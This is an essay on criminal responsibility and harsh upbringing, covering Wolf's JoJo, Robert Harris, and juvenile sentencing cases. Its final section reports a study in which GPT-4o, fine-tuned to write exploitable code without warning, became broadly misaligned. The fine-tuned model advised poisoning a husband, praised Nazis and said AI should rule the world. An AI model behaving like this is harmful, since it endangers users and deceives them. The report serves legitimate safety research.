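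Morse insists that poverty would count toward this verdict only if it had diminished the defendant's rationality when he acted. Lambert, in *A Way Out of the "Rotten Social Background" Stalemate* (2018), argues that research on scarcity can connect poverty to diminished rationality. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir hold that urgent money worries use up mental capacity that people need for reasoning and self-control. With colleagues, they asked shoppers at a New Jersey mall to think about how they would pay for a car repair, then gave them tests of reasoning and attention. Poorer shoppers did about as well as richer ones when the imagined bill was small, but worse when it was large. The researchers also tested sugarcane farmers in India before the harvest, when money was short, and again afterwards, when the same farmers did better.

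Leandro Carvalho and colleagues later compared low-income Americans tested before payday with others tested after it, and found no such difference. Even if the effect is real, doing worse on a puzzle is very different from being unable to see a reason not to rob someone. Each defendant would have to show that scarcity had impaired his own thinking, since Lambert does not propose to excuse poor people as a group. That might help a parent who steals food in the week the rent is due, but it would not have helped Murdock, because his lawyers blamed his childhood and not a shortage of money that night.

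In *Situating guilt*, Coppola (2025) bases a partial excuse on hard choices instead of impaired reasoning. It would apply to people whose long-lasting and continuing hardship unfairly reduced their opportunity to avoid crime, especially where the state had failed to help. Her example is a woman in a poor community who commits fraud to cope with a partner who abuses her and controls her money. She is rational and knows what she is doing, but she has few lawful options. This approach avoids one of Morse's objections to a deprivation defense, that it treats poor people as mentally defective. It works best for crimes that meet a continuing need. It fits Murdock less well, because he had already left the shop and could easily have kept walking.

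### Where a bad childhood counts today

American courts give a defendant's childhood its clearest role when they decide whether to impose the death penalty. In *Lockett v. Ohio* (1978), the Supreme Court held that whoever chooses the sentence must be free to consider any part of the defendant's character or record that he offers as a reason to spare his life. Four years later, in *Eddings v. Oklahoma*, it overturned the death sentence of a boy who had killed a police officer at 16, because the trial judge had refused to consider his violent upbringing. Defense lawyers in death penalty cases now assemble detailed life histories from relatives, teachers and medical records. In 2003, the Court set aside a death sentence because the lawyers had not properly investigated their client's abusive childhood.

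The rule guarantees that a jury can consider the evidence, but the jury may still show no mercy. California executed Robert Harris in 1992 despite his brutal childhood. It is also unclear what the evidence is supposed to prove. In *The "Abuse Excuse" in Capital Sentencing Trials*, Litton asks whether it is relevant to responsibility, to punishment or to neither. The judges who sentenced Ongwen left much the same question open when they reduced his terms by a third.

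Coppola finds broad agreement that disadvantage can justify a lighter sentence in ordinary cases, though judges apply the idea unevenly and at their own discretion. In Canada, however, judges must consider the background circumstances of Indigenous offenders. Zeidman (2022) argues in *Rotten Social Background and Mass Incarceration* that defendants in the United States rarely get to explain themselves at trial, at sentencing or before a parole board. If so, many of them lose the benefit of mitigation even though no judge has rejected it.

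No legislature has adopted deprivation as a defense in its own right. Lambert attributes this to declining faith in the welfare state, politicians' fear of looking soft on crime, and the defense's conflict with a system that emphasizes individual responsibility. Coppola's recent proposal for a partial excuse has not changed the law, nor has the "universal partial defence" that Kennefick (2025) argues for in *The Boundaries of Blame*.

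Some legislators have instead tried to restrict arguments from upbringing. Marzen (2026) examines proposed bans on the "affluenza" defense, the claim that a privileged childhood left an offender unable to understand consequences. The term became famous in 2013, after a psychologist used it in a Texas juvenile court to describe Ethan Couch, a 16-year-old from a wealthy family who had killed four people while driving drunk. The judge gave him ten years of probation. Morse's argument applies to Couch as much as to Murdock. A pampered childhood may help cause reckless driving, but it excuses the driver only if it left him without a capacity needed for responsibility. A law that barred evidence of a pampered childhood but allowed evidence of a deprived one would therefore need a reason other than responsibility, such as compassion for what the deprived child suffered.

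## Robert Harris, JoJo and the ability to see that one's values are wrong

In *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, the philosopher Susan Wolf (1987) imagined a pampered child whose moral education was far worse than Ethan Couch's. JoJo is the favorite son of Jo the First, the sadistic dictator of a small, undeveloped country. His father gives him a special education and lets him watch the daily work of ruling, and JoJo grows up admiring him and sharing his values. As an adult, he sends people to prison, torture or death on a whim. Nobody forces him to do this, and when he asks himself whether he really wants to be this sort of person, he wholeheartedly answers yes.

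Wolf thought it "dubious at best" that JoJo is responsible for what he does, since it is unclear whether anyone with his childhood could have turned out better. The example is useful because JoJo never suffers, so if his upbringing excuses him, pity can't be the reason. The Lord's Resistance Army beat Dominic Ongwen, and Patty Hearst's kidnappers shut her in a closet, so it is hard to tell how much of the sympathy for them is pity rather than a judgment about blame.

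### Acting on desires one endorses

Wolf used the example to argue against the view that Harry Frankfurt had illustrated in 1971 with his willing and unwilling addicts. Frankfurt held that a person is responsible for an act if the desire that moves him to act is the one he wants to be moved by.

Frankfurt's view is attractive partly because it explains cases that older accounts got wrong. Faraci and Shoemaker (2010) explain in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* that philosophers such as Hobbes thought a person acts freely whenever his own desire causes the act. But a kleptomaniac's urge to steal is also her own desire, and she seems unfree. Frankfurt could say that she steals against her deeper wishes. His view also avoids requiring people to have created the self they act from, a demand nobody could meet and which would leave nobody responsible for anything. Frankfurt thought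 it was enough that people can reflect on their desires and govern them.

JoJo passes Frankfurt's test because he wants to torture people, acts on that desire, and wants to have it. Asking whether he also approves of his approval doesn't help, because his father shaped his ideals at every level. So if JoJo is not responsible, endorsing the desires one acts on is not enough to make someone responsible.

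### Wolf's sanity condition

Wolf kept Frankfurt's requirement and added that the self doing the endorsing must be sane. She took her idea of sanity from the M'Naghten rule, the traditional insanity test that English judges set out in 1843. In her version, a sane person can tell right from wrong. Wolf's essay is one of the main sources for the theory that responsibility requires normative competence, the ability to recognize moral reasons and act on them.

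The best argument for the theory is about fairness. When we blame someone, we assume he should have responded to the reasons against what he did. That seems unfair if he could not see those reasons at all, much as it would be unfair to blame a color-blind sailor for confusing a red light with a green one.

Wolf did not require people to have chosen their values to be responsible for them. A girl with kind parents may be as unable to think cruelty acceptable as JoJo is to think it wrong. On Wolf's account, she is responsible for her kindness but he is not responsible for his cruelty, because only her upbringing left her able to see what matters. This difference in treatment is consistent because competence is the ability to get the answer right, and someone who can't help seeing the right answer has that ability. Wolf can also reply to Dressler's fear that excusing people for beliefs they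 did not choose would excuse everyone, since her excuse covers only mistaken values that a person is unable to correct.

Wolf's condition is therefore a structural one, since JoJo's childhood matters only as the cause of his present inability.

Wolf applied the idea to real people. She suggested that Nazis, slaveholders and male chauvinists were not fully responsible either, to the extent that their societies had given them mistaken values they could not help having. Many readers will find this much harder to accept than her verdict on JoJo, partly because other people in the same societies saw that slavery and persecution were wrong.

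Faraci and Shoemaker raise the related objection that JoJo's not knowing that torture is wrong doesn't show that he is unable to know it. His isolation might have kept him from learning something he could have understood. They also object that Wolf treats moral truths as facts that sane people perceive, a view that philosophers who think morality rests on reasonable agreement would reject. This second objection is less serious, because a person could also be unable to understand what others might reasonably agree to. But the first is a real problem for anyone applying Wolf's test, since a lifetime of cruelty is consistent with either mere ignorance or an inability to know better.

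### The crime and childhood of Robert Harris

On 5 July 1978, Robert Harris, who was 25, and his younger brother Daniel were looking for a car to use in a bank robbery in San Diego. They found two teenage friends, John Mayeski and Michael Baker, eating hamburgers in a car. Harris forced the boys at gunpoint to drive to a secluded place, where he promised not to hurt them. As they walked away, he shot them both dead. Afterwards he ate the rest of their hamburgers and joked about posing as a policeman to break the news to their parents. He had been out of prison for about six months after serving a sentence for killing another man.

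Gary Watson (1987) made Harris famous among philosophers with *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil*, which drew on a long newspaper profile. The reporter described a man so hated that even other death row prisoners wanted him executed, and then described his childhood. Harris's father, a violent drinker who insisted the child was not his, kicked Harris's mother in the stomach while she was pregnant, and Harris was born more than two months early. His father went to prison for molesting Harris's sisters. His mother pushed or kicked him away when he tried to touch her, and a sister remembered him begging for affection. At 14 he stole a car and went to a federal youth prison, where other inmates raped him. By the time he got out, he enjoyed torturing animals.

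Watson used the case to test P. F. Strawson's account of blame. If resenting someone means demanding that he show regard for other people, resentment seems to make sense only when he can understand the demand. Harris appeared indifferent to any such demand. The philosopher Robert Wallace describes the "disturbing consequence" that Watson drew out, that extreme evil would exempt a person from responsibility.

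A follower of Strawson can reply that rejecting a demand is different from failing to understand it. Harris knew the boys were afraid of dying, and he used that knowledge to calm them with a promise. But a con man also has to know what his victims fear. Harris's promise shows that he could predict the boys' feelings, but not that he could see their fear as a reason to let them live.

His childhood raises a separate difficulty. Watson thought it makes the cruelty understandable as a response to what others had done to him, though it isn't an ordinary excuse. It doesn't show that he killed by accident or under threat, and it doesn't make the killings any less cruel. Readers therefore feel sympathy for the child while remaining outraged at the man. Watson thought both reactions were appropriate, because Harris was both victim and victimizer, but that they don't form a coherent attitude. He added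 that readers may suspect they would have become just as vile in Harris's place. This suspicion doesn't make Harris any less vile, but it makes it harder to feel superior when condemning him.

Governor Pete Wilson expressed the same two reactions when he refused Harris clemency in April 1992. He said he had great compassion for the child Harris had been but could not excuse the choice Harris made as a man. California executed Harris a few days later.

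A person who is more reluctant to blame Harris than JoJo is probably responding to Harris's suffering. Harris had a better chance than JoJo to learn that killing is wrong, since he lived in a country that forbade it and had already imprisoned him for it. Ongwen's judges mixed his suffering with his poor chance to learn right from wrong when they reduced his sentences.

### Contempt in someone who cannot see the reasons

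The attributionists T. M. Scanlon and Angela Smith reject the claim that blame requires normative competence. If JoJo tortures a farmer, he knows that the farmer is in agony and wants him to stop, but he treats this as no reason to stop. He thereby judges that the farmer's life and pain count for nothing. Attributionists think the farmer may resent that judgment whether or not JoJo was capable of a better one.

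Scanlon argues that blame is a response to what a person's attitudes mean for his relations with other people. If he sees no reason to care whether others live or die, they have good grounds to withdraw the trust and goodwill they would normally offer him, and his inability to change strengthens those grounds. Smith starts from the connection between attitudes and judgments. It makes sense to ask JoJo to justify his contempt for peasants, but not a headache, because the contempt depends on what he thinks about their worth. In her view, this is enough to make the contempt his own, however he acquired it.

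Talbert (2013), in *Unwitting Wrongdoers and the Role of Moral Disagreement in Blame*, addresses the objection that ignorance is a standard excuse. Attributionists can answer that ignorance of fact excuses because it changes what an act expresses. A cook who serves peanuts to a guest without knowing about her allergy shows no disregard for her. But JoJo knows what he is doing to the farmer and disagrees with him only about whether it is permissible. Hartford (2019) explains in *Moral and Factual Ignorance* that, on many prominent accounts, ignorance of fact routinely excuses and ignorance of morality never does. Opponents of these accounts think that both kinds of ignorance should count in the same way.

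Defenders of the competence theory can reply that contempt requires some moral understanding. A tiger ignores its prey's pain but doesn't despise the prey, and if JoJo is as blind to moral reasons as the tiger, perhaps he expresses no contempt either. But JoJo, unlike the tiger, thinks about what he does and has opinions about what peasants deserve, so he is sincere when he in effect tells the farmer that he is worthless.

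The attributionists are therefore right that JoJo is cruel and that his victims can properly hate him for it. Their argument shows that JoJo's cruelty is attributable to him in Watson's sense, but not that it would be fair to imprison or execute him for it.

Mason (2015), in *Moral ignorance and blameworthiness*, thinks philosophers have paid too much attention to whether ignorant wrongdoers were careless in forming their beliefs. She discusses JoJo and Harris alongside ancient slaveholders, and doubts that all the blameworthy people in such cases were careless in this way. In *Replies to Driver, Johnson King and Markovits*, however, she argues that people are open to ordinary blame only once they grasp enough of morality. She puts JoJo below that threshold, though she admits she can't say exactly where it lies.

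### Choosing not to know

Michele Moody-Adams challenged the competence theory in a 1994 essay on culture and responsibility, objecting to the idea that a person's culture can leave him unable to see that its practices are wrong. She argued that customs survive because people keep teaching and defending them, and that those people are usually capable of asking whether the customs are right. A slaveholder's failure to question slavery is therefore not evidence that he was unable to question it.

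Moody-Adams thought that much of what looks like inability is "affected ignorance", which means choosing not to know what one can and should know. One example is a banker who never asks why a client pays in suitcases of cash. Torturers similarly invent harmless-sounding nicknames for their methods to help them avoid thinking about what they do. She also included people who refuse to consider that the accepted opinion might be mistaken.

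Her argument is strong against Wolf's claim about Nazis and slaveholders. They met people who objected, and many of them worked hard to justify themselves, which they would not have needed to do if they had seen nothing to answer. Her argument is weaker against JoJo, because a person can choose not to know something only if they at least suspect there is something to find out, and Wolf's story gives JoJo no such suspicion. One could reply that his victims' screams should have made him suspicious, but a boy whose father has always treated those screams as a sign of good government may not hear them as an objection.

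Researchers who study moral ignorance currently disagree about the same question. Theisen and Andow (2026), in *The exculpatory potential of moral ignorance*, describe "volitionists", for whom the excuse depends on whether a person met his obligations to inform himself. On this view, two people with equally bad values may deserve different blame if only one of them passed up a chance to examine those values.

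### What ordinary people think of JoJo

Wolf assumed that readers would agree with her about JoJo before they had any theory. When Faraci and Shoemaker taught the example, their students did not agree. The students could hardly believe that JoJo was unable to recognize torture as wrong, and they accepted Wolf's conclusion only after a lot of coaching about an isolated island full of propaganda. When the discussion moved to a real case, Saddam Hussein's son Uday, they again thought the dictator's son was responsible.

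Faraci and Shoemaker then ran an experiment at Bowling Green State University. They wrote three stories, gave each one to 30 students, and asked them to rate how blameworthy JoJo was, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely), for sending people to prison, torture and death.

In one story, JoJo was a sadistic dictator, with no mention of his childhood. His average rating was 5.8, and half the students gave him a 7. Another story was close to Wolf's original, but added that the country was "entirely cut off from the outside world". This JoJo's average rating was 4.77, and no student thought him entirely blameless. In the remaining story, he had the same upbringing but spent a year in a developed country when he was 21. He learned that leaders there respect their subjects, but still tortured people after he returned home. His average rating was 4.93, not significantly different from that of the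 JoJo who had never left.

The students evidently thought JoJo's upbringing modestly reduced his blame. This is good evidence against Wolf's claim about what readers naturally think, but it doesn't refute her theory. None of the stories said that JoJo was *unable* to see that torture is wrong. A student who assumed he could have seen it might blame him and still agree with Wolf that someone who lacked that ability would be exempt.

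The effect of the year abroad is also uncertain. Faraci and Shoemaker expected it to increase blame, and they admit their groups may have been too small to show a difference. They suggest that mere exposure to decent values might not be enough to change someone as thoroughly indoctrinated as JoJo.

*Huck vs. JoJo* (Faraci and Shoemaker, 2014) followed this up with a less exotic character named Tom. In one version, Tom grows up in New Orleans, where adults teach him to respect everyone, but he becomes a racist as an adult. In another, he grows up on an isolated island in the Louisiana bayous, where adults teach him that he has a duty to humiliate people who aren't white. In both, he moves to a new town at 25 and spits on a black man who has fallen in the street. Eighty-four people read each version. Their average blame rating was 6.68 for the Tom from New Orleans and 5.4 for the Tom from the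 island.

Other participants read that Tom went against his beliefs and helped the man up. They praised the Tom from the island more (5.40) than the Tom from New Orleans (4.28). If a bad upbringing simply made people less responsible for whatever they did, it should have lowered praise as well as blame. Faraci and Shoemaker proposed that people were responding to how hard it was for Tom to see that his beliefs were wrong. They compared him to someone who has learned since childhood that the duck-rabbit drawing shows only a duck. That person will find it hard to see the rabbit, so observers make allowances if he misses it and are impressed if he spots it.

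This explanation makes competence a matter of degree. Someone who finds it hard to see that his values are wrong may still be able to, so his upbringing would lessen his blame but not remove it.

In *Good Selves, True Selves*, Faraci and Shoemaker repeated their study with 307 people online. The reduction in blame appeared again, but the increase in praise was less clear. They also asked participants whether Tom's act expressed "the person he really is deep down inside". Participants thought spitting on the man expressed this less when Tom came from the island, and statistical analysis suggested that this belief partly explained why they blamed him less.

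That result complicates the case for normative competence. Daigle and Demaree-Cotton note in *Blame Mitigation* that supporters of the competence theory had thought a theory about people's deep selves could not explain reduced blame in such cases. But if observers think a bad upbringing makes an act less truly the person's own, a theory closer to Frankfurt's might explain the reduction.

Faraci and Shoemaker point out two weaknesses in this kind of study. When participants call Tom blameworthy, they could mean that he has a bad character, that he made a bad decision or that he showed too little regard for the man he spat on. The participants were also observers, who can easily give someone the benefit of the doubt. The victim might care much less about where Tom grew up.

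Research on other offenders suggests that people consider what caused an offender's impairment, as well as what the offender is able to do. Palo Alto University's *I was Born this Way* summarizes experiments by Philip Robbins and Paul Litton, in which people blamed mentally disordered offenders more when the disorder was genetic than when it came from the environment. Nobody chooses their genes or their childhood, so Wolf's theory gives no reason to treat the two kinds of offender differently if they are equally impaired.

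People may blame an offender less without choosing a lighter punishment. *Love, Money, and Blame* reports three experiments with 893 participants in all. In the first, childhood abuse and childhood poverty each reduced blame for a crime, but neither reduced the punishment people chose.

### Someone who can state the rule and rejects it

Suppose JoJo comes home from his year abroad and writes an essay on why torture is wrong. He correctly explains that a prisoner's pain matters as much as a ruler's, and that power gives a ruler no right to inflict it. He then says he rejects all this and signs an order to torture a farmer.

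On Frankfurt's view, JoJo is plainly responsible because he wants to torture the farmer and approves of wanting to. His essay strengthens the case, since it shows that he has considered a different way of life and prefers his own.

Wolf's test is harder to apply because a person can explain a rule without seeing any reason to follow it. A scholar may know which foods a religion forbids, and why believers care, yet see no reason to avoid those foods himself. JoJo may understand morality only in this way. If so, and if no argument or experience could make a prisoner's pain matter to him, he lacks normative competence. Wolf would then exempt him from responsibility, however good his essay is.

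But he may also find what he wrote compelling. Suppose he hesitates to torture a prisoner who was his childhood nurse, or is outraged when a rival tortures his friend and can explain why it was wrong. Then he can recognize the reasons against torture and is refusing to apply them to people he looks down on, so he is responsible on Wolf's view as well as Frankfurt's.

Attributionists would blame JoJo in either case, because he treats the farmer's pain as unimportant whether or not he could do better. Anyone who thinks competence matters needs evidence from outside the essay. Reciting a moral rule would show little, since even a language model can do it easily, and Dr. Abbo's high assessment of Ongwen's moral reasoning has a similar limitation. Better evidence would be that JoJo sometimes spares people when he gains nothing by it, or changes his mind after learning what a punishment did to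 someone. Hiding his crimes would be weaker evidence than either of these, because he might fear being caught without being ashamed.

In practice, the verdict on such a defendant may depend on who bears the burden of proof. English law and most American states require the defendant to prove insanity, and a prosecutor would read JoJo's essay to the jury to show that he knew torture was wrong.

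## Christopher Simmons and the reduced culpability of adolescents

In 1993, Christopher Simmons, a 17-year-old high school student in Missouri, told two younger friends that he wanted to murder someone. He assured them that they could "get away with it" because they were minors, so he evidently knew that the law punished murder. He had not been isolated like JoJo or held captive like Dominic Ongwen, and the argument for blaming him less rested mainly on his age.

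According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), one of Simmons's two friends left before the crime began. Simmons and the other, 15-year-old Charles Benjamin, broke into Shirley Crook's house at night. Simmons recognized her from a car accident involving them both, and later admitted that this confirmed his resolve to kill her. They bound her with duct tape, drove her to a state park in her minivan and threw her off a railroad bridge into a river, where she drowned. Simmons bragged about the killing to friends.

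Missouri tried Simmons as an adult. When his lawyer asked the jurors to treat his age as a reason for a lighter sentence, the prosecutor replied, "Seventeen years old. Isn't that scary?" The jury recommended death. Missouri's highest court later replaced the sentence with life without parole, and in 2005 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that decision five to four, ruling that nobody may be executed for a crime committed before the age of 18.

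### The Court's three grounds

Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, noted that 30 states already barred the death penalty for juvenile offenders, including 12 that had no death penalty. He also argued that the death penalty is reserved for the worst offenders, and that courts cannot reliably identify juveniles as such.

Kennedy first argued that adolescents are immature and act more rashly than adults, which is one reason almost every state stops them from voting or serving on juries. He added that a teenager is very unlikely to weigh the chance of execution before killing someone, so the penalty would hardly deter him. As Justice Antonin Scalia pointed out in his dissent, this fits Simmons poorly, because he planned the murder and thought about how the law would treat him.

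Kennedy next argued that juveniles are more easily influenced than adults and have less power to get away from bad influences. An adult can move out of a violent home, but a 15-year-old who does so is treated as a runaway. Kennedy concluded that the young have a better claim to forgiveness for failing to escape their surroundings. Simmons had a difficult home, and psychologists later called him easily manipulated, but he was the one who recruited younger boys.

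Kennedy's remaining ground was that a juvenile's character is still forming, so even a terrible crime is weaker evidence of "irretrievably depraved character" than it would be in an adult. This is the only ground that easily applies to a ringleader who planned his crime, because it doesn't depend on how he came to commit it.

Missouri argued that jurors should decide case by case whether a particular 17-year-old deserved to die. Kennedy feared that a brutal crime would make them disregard the offender's youth, or even hold it against him, as Simmons's prosecutor had urged. He admitted that some people under 18 are more mature than some adults will ever be, but thought the law had to draw a line.

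In *The Moral Asymmetry of Juvenile and Adult Offenders*, Brink (2019) argues for a less rigid age line for punishment in general. He would presume that juveniles are less culpable, but let prosecutors rebut this for a 16- or 17-year-old who is as competent as an adult. He also doubts that a 17-year-old deserves any less punishment for murder or torture, because anyone with basic moral understanding can see that they are wrong. But competence, as Brink defines it, also includes the ability to control one's conduct, and a boy who knows murder is wrong may still be worse than an adult at resisting pressure from his friends.

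### Judgment alone and in company

In 2005, the psychologists Margo Gardner and Laurence Steinberg tested how much the presence of friends affects risk-taking. They had 306 people play a driving game that rewarded them for going further but punished them for crashing. Some played alone and others played with two people their own age present. In company, the 13- to 16-year-olds took about twice as many risks and the 18- to 22-year-olds took about 50% more. Company made no difference to those aged 24 and over.

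Steinberg and other colleagues later tested 935 people between the ages of 10 and 30. Basic intellectual abilities, such as memory and verbal fluency, reached adult levels at about 16, while impulse control and resistance to peer pressure kept improving after 18. Adolescents may therefore reason nearly as well as adults when calm and alone, but worse when excited and among friends.

These results support leniency much more strongly for a boy who joins a robbery on a dare than for one who has planned a murder. Simmons made his plans while talking with friends, and their company may have emboldened him even though he was the leader. But playing a video game is very different from killing someone, and the experiments can't show how much his friends' company affected him.

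### What a crime reveals and whether the offender will change

When Kennedy wrote about unformed character, he made two claims without separating them. One is that a juvenile's crime reveals less about who he is, and the other is that he will probably change. The phrase "irretrievably depraved" combines them, since "depraved" describes the offender as he is and "irretrievably" predicts his future.

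Either claim can be true without the other. A man who has been cruel all his life may murder someone at 45 and become gentle after a religious conversion in prison. He changed, but the murder showed what he was like at the time. If a boy kills out of character to impress his friends and then becomes cruel during thirty years in a violent prison, his crime revealed little about him even though he did not improve.

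Good evidence supports the prediction that adolescents will change. Researchers on the Pathways to Desistance project followed 1,354 adolescents who had committed serious crimes in the Phoenix and Philadelphia areas. Over seven years, only about one in ten continued to offend at a high rate. Very few of the 1,354 had killed anyone, however. Tarika Daftary-Kapur and Tina Zottoli studied 174 prisoners from Philadelphia who had received life without parole for homicides they committed as juveniles and had later won release. An average of 21 months after release, the police had rearrested six of them, and courts had convicted two.

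Those former prisoners had grown middle-aged or old in custody, and people who commit murder at 30 also become much less dangerous by 60. The Philadelphia figures therefore strongly support letting a parole board reconsider long sentences, but not a special rule for the young.

The likelihood that someone will change does not reduce their blame for what they have already done. If it did, a language model would have an excuse simply because its developer could easily retrain it.

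The claim about what the crime reveals bears more directly on blame, but it doesn't establish reduced culpability on its own, because adults who kill out of character are still guilty of murder. Morse (2020), in *Against the Received Wisdom*, suggests that minors may be less culpable because people need time to test their ways of reasoning against experience before those ways are fully their own, and minors have not had enough. He compares them to Patty Hearst, assuming for the sake of argument that her captors had converted her. She would have needed some time living as Tania before she was fully responsible for being Tania.

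Morse offers this argument to others but does not find it persuasive, and would not excuse Hearst or Simmons because of it. It is still the best version of the argument from unformed character, since it explains why youth would reduce blame even for a boy who never reforms. It resembles Michael Moore's idea that Hearst lacked a fair chance to accept or reject her new beliefs. A 17-year-old has held his parents' values for years, but has had little time to examine them with nearly adult reasoning. Ongwen had little freedom to test his values, though he held them for many more years.

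### From *Roper* to *Jones v. Mississippi*

In later cases, the Court relied heavily on the prospect that juveniles would change. In *Graham v. Florida* (2010), it barred life without parole for juveniles who had not killed anyone, and required states to give them a realistic chance to earn release by showing that they had matured. In *Miller v. Alabama* (2012), it ruled that states could still impose that sentence on juveniles who had killed, but could not make it automatic. A judge or jury had to consider the offender's youth first.

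The Court expected such sentences to become "uncommon", but that did not happen everywhere. Civil rights groups told the Court that Louisiana courts imposed life without parole on 62% of the juveniles they convicted of homicide between 2012 and 2017, according to The New Republic's *Blame Anthony Kennedy for the Supreme Court's Mangled Ruling*.

In *Montgomery v. Louisiana* (2016), the Court applied *Miller* to old cases. Henry Montgomery had killed a deputy sheriff in 1963, when he was 17, and he left prison in 2021 at 75. The Court said in his case that life without parole was only for the rare juvenile whose crime reflected permanent incorrigibility, meaning that he could never reform. But in *Jones v. Mississippi* (2021), it held by six votes to three that a judge did not have to find that a juvenile was permanently incorrigible before imposing that sentence. The judge only had to be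 able to consider the defendant's youth and choose a lighter sentence.

Some judges still find young offenders permanently incorrigible. In July 2026, a Georgia judge sentenced Colt Gray, now 16, to life without parole for killing two students and two teachers at his school when he was 14. According to Between The Lines' *Opposition to U.S. Youth Life Without Parole Sentences Drives Campaign for Reform*, the judge found him permanently incorrigible because of his online obsession with mass shooters. The obsession is good evidence of what Gray cared about at 14, but it doesn't reliably predict what he will care about at 40. The Court warned in *Roper* that even expert psychologists struggle to distinguish passing immaturity from permanent corruption.

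### Offenders aged 18 to 20

The Supreme Court has not extended these protections to people who were 18 or older at the time of their crime, but some state courts have done so under their own constitutions. In 2021, Washington's highest court barred automatic life without parole for anyone who committed the crime before turning 21. Michigan's highest court did the same for 18-year-olds in 2022.

Massachusetts went further in January 2024, in the case of Sheldon Mattis, who had received life without parole for a murder at 18. CommonWealth Beacon's *No life without parole for those under 21, SJC rules* explains that the state's highest court barred the sentence for anyone under 21, even at a judge's discretion. In April 2025, Michigan's Supreme Court extended its ban on automatic life-without-parole sentences to 19- and 20-year-olds. WEMU's *Michigan Supreme Court strikes down automatic life-without-parole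 for 19 and 20-year-olds* (2025) reported that roughly 580 prisoners would need new sentencing hearings.

The litigation has continued in 2026. In a February brief published by the Juvenile Law Center (2026), lawyers for Doneale Feazell argued that his sentence of life without parole for a crime he committed at 18 violates Nevada's constitution. In July, Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a fixed term of 50 to 75 years for James Eads, who was 16 in 1992 when he shot a 17-year-old because of a T-shirt representing a rival gang. Law360's *Michigan Justices Nix Teen's 'Cruel' 50-Year Murder Sentence* (2026) reports that the court ruled six to one against the sentence, partly because a young offender might die before he could apply for parole.

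That same week, the court set rules for when prosecutors can use psychological evidence at resentencing hearings (Jackson, 2026, *Michigan high court expands resentencing for youthful offenders, sets psychologist testimony rules*). Disputes about how much a prisoner has changed will become more common as more of these cases return to court.

### What brain research can settle

In *People v. Taylor (Mich. 2025)*, which concerned 19- and 20-year-olds, the judges relied on the "exceptional neuroplasticity" of the late-adolescent brain, its capacity to reorganize itself. Ferguson (2025) reports in *Mich. Justices Bar Mandatory Life Terms For 19-, 20-Year-Olds* that dissenting judges objected to reshaping the law with a "parade of neuroscientific studies".

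Morse thinks it is a category error to argue directly from an immature brain to reduced responsibility, because the law judges people by their acts and mental states, not by the physical maturity of their brains. A brain scan matters only if it helps show that someone lacks a psychological ability that responsibility requires. Even then, the difference between adolescents and adults has to be large enough to justify treating them differently. Morse points out that impulsiveness is not a defense for adults and would not ordinarily reduce their sentences.

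By this standard, the Massachusetts case had more relevant evidence. *Constitutionality of Sentencing "Emerging Adults" to Life Imprisonment* reports the trial court's finding that people aged 18 to 20 are less able to control their impulses, and that when emotionally aroused they react more like 16- and 17-year-olds than like people over 20. This finding concerns behavior, so it could be relevant to blame, whereas neuroplasticity mainly supports the prediction that an offender can change.

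### Leniency because the young cannot vote

In *The Age of Culpability* (2018), the legal philosopher Gideon Yaffe argues that everyone under 18 deserves leniency, including Simmons. He rejects the usual argument, that minors are on average less mature than adults, because some 17-year-olds are as mature as adults. He adds that if girls matured two years earlier than boys, this argument would favor denying leniency to 16- and 17-year-old girls but not to boys of the same age. He finds this unacceptable and looks for a basis for leniency that all minors share.

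One theory holds that adolescents are less culpable than adults because they cannot vote. On this theory, a person's criminal culpability depends on how far their act shows too little regard for their legal reasons to obey the law. The strength of those reasons depends partly on how much say the person has over the law, and minors have less say than adults, although they can speak and protest. On this view, Simmons had a weaker legal reason not to kill than an adult would have had, so killing showed less disregard for the law than it would have in an adult.

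Morse and Brink do not accept that leniency must cover every minor. Morse reports that only one student in his seminar shared Yaffe's conviction that all minors should receive leniency, whatever the evidence about their maturity. Brink says he would take a difference in maturity between girls and boys seriously if there were good evidence for it, but he knows of none.

Yaffe's theory seems especially strange when applied to murder. A review of *The Age of Culpability* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that the law adds nothing to the moral reasons against killing someone for a thrill, and that those reasons were as strong for Simmons as for any adult. Yaffe replies that the state may punish only violations of law, so legal reasons are the ones that count. His example is that it would be wrong to punish a man for raping his wife at a time when the law did not forbid it. The reviewer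 doubts this, but answers that if Yaffe is right, the example shows only that punishment needs a law, because the husband had the same overwhelming reason not to rape his wife before the law changed.

Brink objects that foreign visitors can't vote either, yet don't deserve lighter sentences for murder. Yaffe says that visitors accept a country's laws by choosing to enter it. Brink doubts that entering a country means agreeing to every law, and thinks a state could just as easily claim that a juvenile accepts adult punishment by choosing to commit a crime.

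Yaffe also has to explain why the state may deny children the vote. He argues that parents have a legitimate interest in passing on their values, but that letting children vote while their parents have so much control over them would give parents too much influence. Morse thinks the much simpler reason is that children lack the judgment and experience to vote. If Morse is right, Yaffe's argument depends on the immaturity it was meant to replace.

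Brink adds that it would be wrong to punish 8-year-olds as adults even if they could vote. It is also hard to believe that Austria made 16-year-old murderers more blameworthy by lowering its voting age to 16 in 2007.

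## A language model that turned harmful after training on insecure code

Researchers can copy a language model, train each copy on different examples and compare the results. No court could run a similar test on Christopher Simmons by raising a second one in a different home to find out whether he would still have killed Shirley Crook. In early 2025, Jan Betley, a researcher at the nonprofit Truthful AI, and his colleagues made this kind of comparison with a model they had trained to write insecure code. Although the training covered only one narrow kind of bad conduct, the model's behavior became worse in many unrelated ways.

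### The experiment

The team started with GPT-4o, which powered most versions of ChatGPT at the time. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they fine-tuned it on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for something ordinary, such as a function that copies a file, and the assistant replied with code that hackers could exploit, without warning the user. Nothing in the examples suggested that AI should enslave people or that Hitler was admirable.

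In an earlier experiment, the group trained a model to prefer risky bets and found that it then described itself as risk-seeking. So they asked the new model to rate itself. It gave its code 15 out of 100 for security and itself 40 out of 100 for alignment, meaning how well its conduct fits human values. The low score led them to try questions unrelated to code. When a user said she'd had enough of her husband, the model recommended baking him muffins laced with antifreeze. In other answers, it praised the Nazis or said that AI should rule the world. Betley called the result a "totally accidental finding", and the team named the effect emergent misalignment.

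The model gave clearly harmful answers 20% of the time on a set of eight questions and 5.9% of the time on a set of 48. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), the team picked the eight afterwards because their answers were interesting, but had fixed the 48 in advance. The lower figure is therefore the fairer estimate. It is still a large increase, because GPT-4o almost never gave such answers without the extra training.

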